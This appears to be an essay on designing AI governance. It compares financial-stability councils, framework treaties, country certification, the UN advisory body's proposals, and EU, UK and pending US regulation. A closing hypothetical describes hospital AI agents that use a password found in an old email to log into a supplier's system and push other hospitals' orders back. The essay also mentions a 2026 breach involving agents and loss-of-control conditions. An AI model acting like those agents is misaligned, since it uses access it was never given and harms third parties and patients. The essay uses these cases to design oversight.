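In April 2009 the G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to replace a smaller forum set up in 1999. It brings together finance ministries, central banks, supervisors and the organisations that write financial standards. It is not based on a treaty and cannot inspect or fine a bank. Its members review one another's rules and publish the results. Each year the FSB also lists the world's most systemically important banks, and national supervisors require those banks to hold extra capital.

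The United States created its own council, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), in 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the heads of the main financial regulators have votes. Its strongest power addresses the AIG problem. By a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, it can place a company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It can also recommend stricter rules to another regulator, which must adopt them or explain in writing why not. A research office supports the council and can demand data from financial companies.

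Nobody can count the crises that these bodies prevented, so the evidence must come from how they used their powers. FSOC placed four companies under extra supervision by the Federal Reserve: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. GE Capital then sold more than half its assets and was free of the supervision by 2016, which suggests that the power can change how a company behaves. But MetLife sued and won, because a judge found that FSOC had not considered the costs or followed its own guidance. FSOC released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, so none of the four remained under the extra supervision.

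FSOC's recommendations also had a mixed record. In 2012 it pressed the Securities and Exchange Commission to make money market funds safer, after the commission dropped its own plan. The commission adopted new rules in 2014, but investors rushed to withdraw their money again in March 2020 and the Federal Reserve had to step in.

The FSB's best-known test came in 2023, when Credit Suisse began to fail. The bank had been on the FSB's list for years, and Swiss authorities had a plan for closing it in an orderly way. Instead, they arranged a sale to UBS with state support. The FSB has helped make large banks hold more capital, but its members still improvise in an emergency.

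Before 2008, officials were already meeting to discuss risks across the financial system, in the forum that the FSB replaced and in a US presidential working group. But the US group could not put a company like AIG under supervision, so FSOC's power to do that was new. The record of the FSB and FSOC also suggests that an AI council would need its own access to developers' information and a legal test for intervening that courts would uphold. If a politician chairs the council, companies can expect its scrutiny of them to change after elections.

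### A framework treaty with protocols

Internationally, the most familiar way to combine broad and narrow rules is a framework treaty. Countries first agree on definitions, a secretariat and regular meetings, and then add protocols with specific duties, which each country can accept or refuse. The Vienna Convention of 1985 imposed few specific duties, but it gave governments a forum to negotiate the Montreal Protocol on ozone two years later. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works similarly, but a country that joins must accept at least two of its protocols.

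An AI framework could have one protocol for frontier models, applying above a set capability level, and others for biological design tools or military uses. A country that refused inspections could still join a protocol on incident reports. The UN's advisory body on AI suggested this structure for one narrow subject, training data. Its report described voluntary arrangements that governments and others would develop "one by one, as protocols to a framework of principles and definitions".

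Separate protocols would have separate memberships, though, and equal legal standing unless the framework ranked them. If a biology protocol let researchers share a design tool and the frontier protocol restricted it, a government could comply with whichever it preferred, as governments did with seeds and patents. The framework would therefore need a clause on conflicts between protocols from the start, while few countries had an interest in how those conflicts were resolved. Nearly every country could also join the framework while hardly any joined the protocol that matters.

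### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries whose own regulators met them. It would never need to inspect the leading developers itself. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

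The proposal borrows from three existing systems:

- **Aviation.** Besides ICAO's audits of governments, the US aviation regulator makes its own assessment against ICAO's standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if their government falls short.
- **Shipping.** Countries write enforcement of the IMO's standards into their own laws, and port officials can detain a foreign ship that breaks them.
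- **Money laundering.** The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) checks a country's laws and also whether they achieve eleven outcomes in practice. It puts weak performers on public "grey" and "black" lists, which makes banks elsewhere more cautious about dealing with them.

Under the AI version, a certified country would license any training run above a set amount of compute (for example, 10^24 FLOP), the companies doing such training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A small country could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies. The United States or China would use its own inspectors, so foreign officials would not see its developers' secrets.

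Trager and colleagues' most original suggestion is to enforce the import and export bans by making them a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks a treaty normally takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to others. Under this proposal, a certified country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk its own certificate, so governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the bans.

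This design lets each country decide how to divide the work between issue bodies and a capability regulator. A government could assign oversight of frontier models to one agency or split it among several, as long as the results met the standard. Trager and colleagues expect one agency to work better, partly because legislators would struggle to write separate standards for every use.

The UN's advisory body pointed out a weakness in the aviation comparison. Officials can easily tell an airliner from a bomber, but a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model. Trager and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining civilian AI by who builds it. Their proposal would cover a commercial model during training even if an army later bought it, but not a model that a defence ministry built for itself.

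Trade bans also work best on countries that need the market. FATF's lists have pushed several middle-sized economies to change their laws. But it did not blacklist Russia after suspending its membership in 2023, although Ukraine had asked it to. Refusing to certify the United States or China would be far more expensive, since products everywhere now contain work done by their models. Trager and colleagues concede that the stronger version could collapse if a key market left. Trade bans are a more promising way to bring in the next twenty countries than to discipline the United States and China.

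### A coordinating office at the UN

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, considered whether the world needed a new AI agency. In its final report, released on 19 September 2024 (United Nations, 2024), the body instead recommended a small office inside the UN Secretariat.

The office would have served the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, advised the Secretary-General, and kept the UN's agencies informed about one another's work. Its staff would have come partly from those agencies. Its first subjects were to include how countries define risk thresholds, which would have brought capability into an otherwise issue-based system. But the office could not have given orders to developers or other agencies.

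The advisory body gave practical reasons for stopping there. Nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, governments had little interest in an expensive organisation, and the members wanted something achievable within a year. They also thought the nuclear analogy was limited, because AI's strongest capabilities are spread across companies and countries, and using AI as a weapon would be inexpensive and hard to detect.

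The advisory body named possible thresholds that might change its position, including "the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems being developed", systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 may meet the first threshold, which requires only a prospect of uncontrollable systems. The victim contained the attack, but the UN's scientific panel has since said that the main conditions for loss of control came together in that case. The breach doesn't clearly meet the second threshold, since OpenAI identified the agents as its own. The advisory body also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late, which is an argument against its own caution.

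Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, show that governments only asked the Secretary-General to propose an office, which would cover digital cooperation in general.

### How the EU, Britain and the United States divide the work

The EU already has a combined system. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise the products and services built on them. Medical device authorities still supervise devices that contain AI, and financial supervisors generally still oversee the AI that banks use.

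Article 75 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, covers two difficult cases at the boundary between models and applications. If one company makes both the model and the application, the AI Office can supervise the application too. If a national authority is investigating an application built on another company's model and can't get information about that model, it can ask the AI Office, which must obtain the information and pass it on within 30 days. This gives national authorities a formal way to refer problems, though 30 days is a long time if a fault is spreading.

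Under the Act, the model's developer reports incidents to the AI Office, while companies that provide high-risk applications report to the authority of the country where the harm occurred. Two companies can therefore file separate reports on the same event, and someone has to notice that both concern the same model.

Britain chose a lighter arrangement, set out in a 2023 policy, in which existing regulators for medicine, finance, communications and other fields apply common principles to AI. A central body, now called the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models and studies their dangers. The institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. But the government set the institute up without legal power to demand access to models or stop a release. If it found that a model was dangerous, it would have to rely on persuasion, and the regulators that could issue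 orders had authority only over particular uses.

The United States may end up with a stronger central body than either. Hashim and colleagues compared the three main bills before Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law. All three would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and power to block a release |
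| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the broadest proposal. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grew or require human oversight of AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

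None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws, but legislators reached that position only after an argument. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft from June, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version of FRONTIER would instead have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states in control of how people deploy and use AI.

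A fourth bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If Congress passed both this bill and the SAFE AI Act, two federal departments could stop the same model, and a company might not know whose permission it needed to restart it.

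### Rules for the boundary

In the simplest division, the capability regulator oversees the model and issue bodies oversee its uses. The June draft in Congress instead did not apply after deployment, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. That limit would be a mistake in a combined system, because users often discover a model's faults after release, and only the developer can correct them in the model itself. The capability regulator should keep its authority over the model for as long as anyone runs it.

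Jurisdiction will still be disputed in some cases, such as when a company retrains a frontier model for use in power stations. One named official should decide within days which regulator is responsible, and both regulators should be able to act in the meantime. Nobody had that job for HFCs, so governments could spend years saying that the gases belonged in the other forum.

Referrals between the issue bodies and the capability regulator should depend on facts that an official can recognise without understanding the danger. AIG's supervisors thought its credit default swaps were harmless, so a rule telling them to refer anything dangerous would not have helped. An issue body could be required to notify the capability regulator whenever an AI agent enters a system it was not assigned to, or when the same fault appears at two unrelated companies. In the other direction, the capability regulator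 would send any biology test result above a set level to the health and biosecurity agencies before the model is released.

One office should receive all incident reports and copy them to every authority concerned. Suppose a faulty model causes eight near misses in a month, two in each of four industries, and each industry's regulator opens an investigation only after three. No regulator would investigate if each saw only its own industry's reports, but an office that received all eight would.

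The reports also have to include events in which nobody was hurt, which state laws on frontier models mostly leave out. The June draft did not require actual harm, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, so it would have produced earlier warnings but also many more reports, and the office would need enough staff to read them.

When an issue body and the capability regulator set different safety requirements, a company can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one. That doesn't work when they demand opposite things. After an incident, a privacy regulator might tell a company to delete its records of users' conversations while the capability regulator needs them as evidence. The law should settle foreseeable conflicts like this in advance, for example by requiring the company to keep the records under seal for a fixed period. The official who decides jurisdiction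 could settle the rest.

Issue bodies and the capability regulator should each be able to order a model stopped within their own field, and only the regulator that issued the order, or a court, should be able to lift it. Otherwise, a developer could go from one regulator to the next until it found one willing to let the model run.

### One model, from training to an incident

Suppose a company in a country with these rules plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to bring it under the capability regulator. The company registers the project, and inspectors check how it will protect the model's weights and isolate its tests. Health and transport officials are not yet involved.

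Four months later, the company wants to use an early version for its own research. An issue body would have no reason to look at this, but the capability regulator tests the model first. The regulator's biologists find that the model could give a novice substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. The regulator refers this finding to the biosecurity agency, which asks DNA suppliers to check certain orders more carefully. The regulator allows the company to sell access to the model with those abilities blocked, but not to publish the weights.

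A hospital group then buys access to the model to schedule operations and order supplies. The medical regulator has to approve this use, and it gets the model's test results from the capability regulator instead of repeating the tests.

One Monday, the hospital runs short of surgical gloves. Its AI agents find a supplier's password in an old email, log in to the supplier's system and move other hospitals' orders down the queue. Two hospitals postpone operations, but nobody is injured. If the law required reports only of serious harm, a regulator might never learn of this event.

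Under the combined system, the hospital reports the incident to the shared incident office the next day. The medical regulator orders the hospital to turn off automatic purchasing. The office also finds a report from the previous week, in which agents at a warehouse company used a password in the same way. Because the same fault occurred at two unrelated organizations, the office treats it as a problem with the model and sends the case to the capability regulator. That regulator orders the developer to stop the model's agents from using any password that a customer has not given them.

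The order causes trouble at another hospital, whose emergency staffing system relies on stored passwords. The medical regulator can't lift the order, but it can explain to the capability regulator how the order endangers patients. The capability regulator then exempts that system until the developer has fixed the model, on the condition that a person approves each login.

The glove supplier turns out to be in a neighbouring country. If both countries belong to a certification system like the one Trager and colleagues proposed, the incident office has to warn its foreign counterpart, and a government that hid the report could lose its certificate. Without such a system, the warning depends on goodwill.

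Suppose the army had bought the same model to manage its supplies. Exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), and governments often don't publish the rules that apply instead. The army's agents could have been using other people's passwords for weeks before the hospital's agents did, and the incident office would not have received a report.
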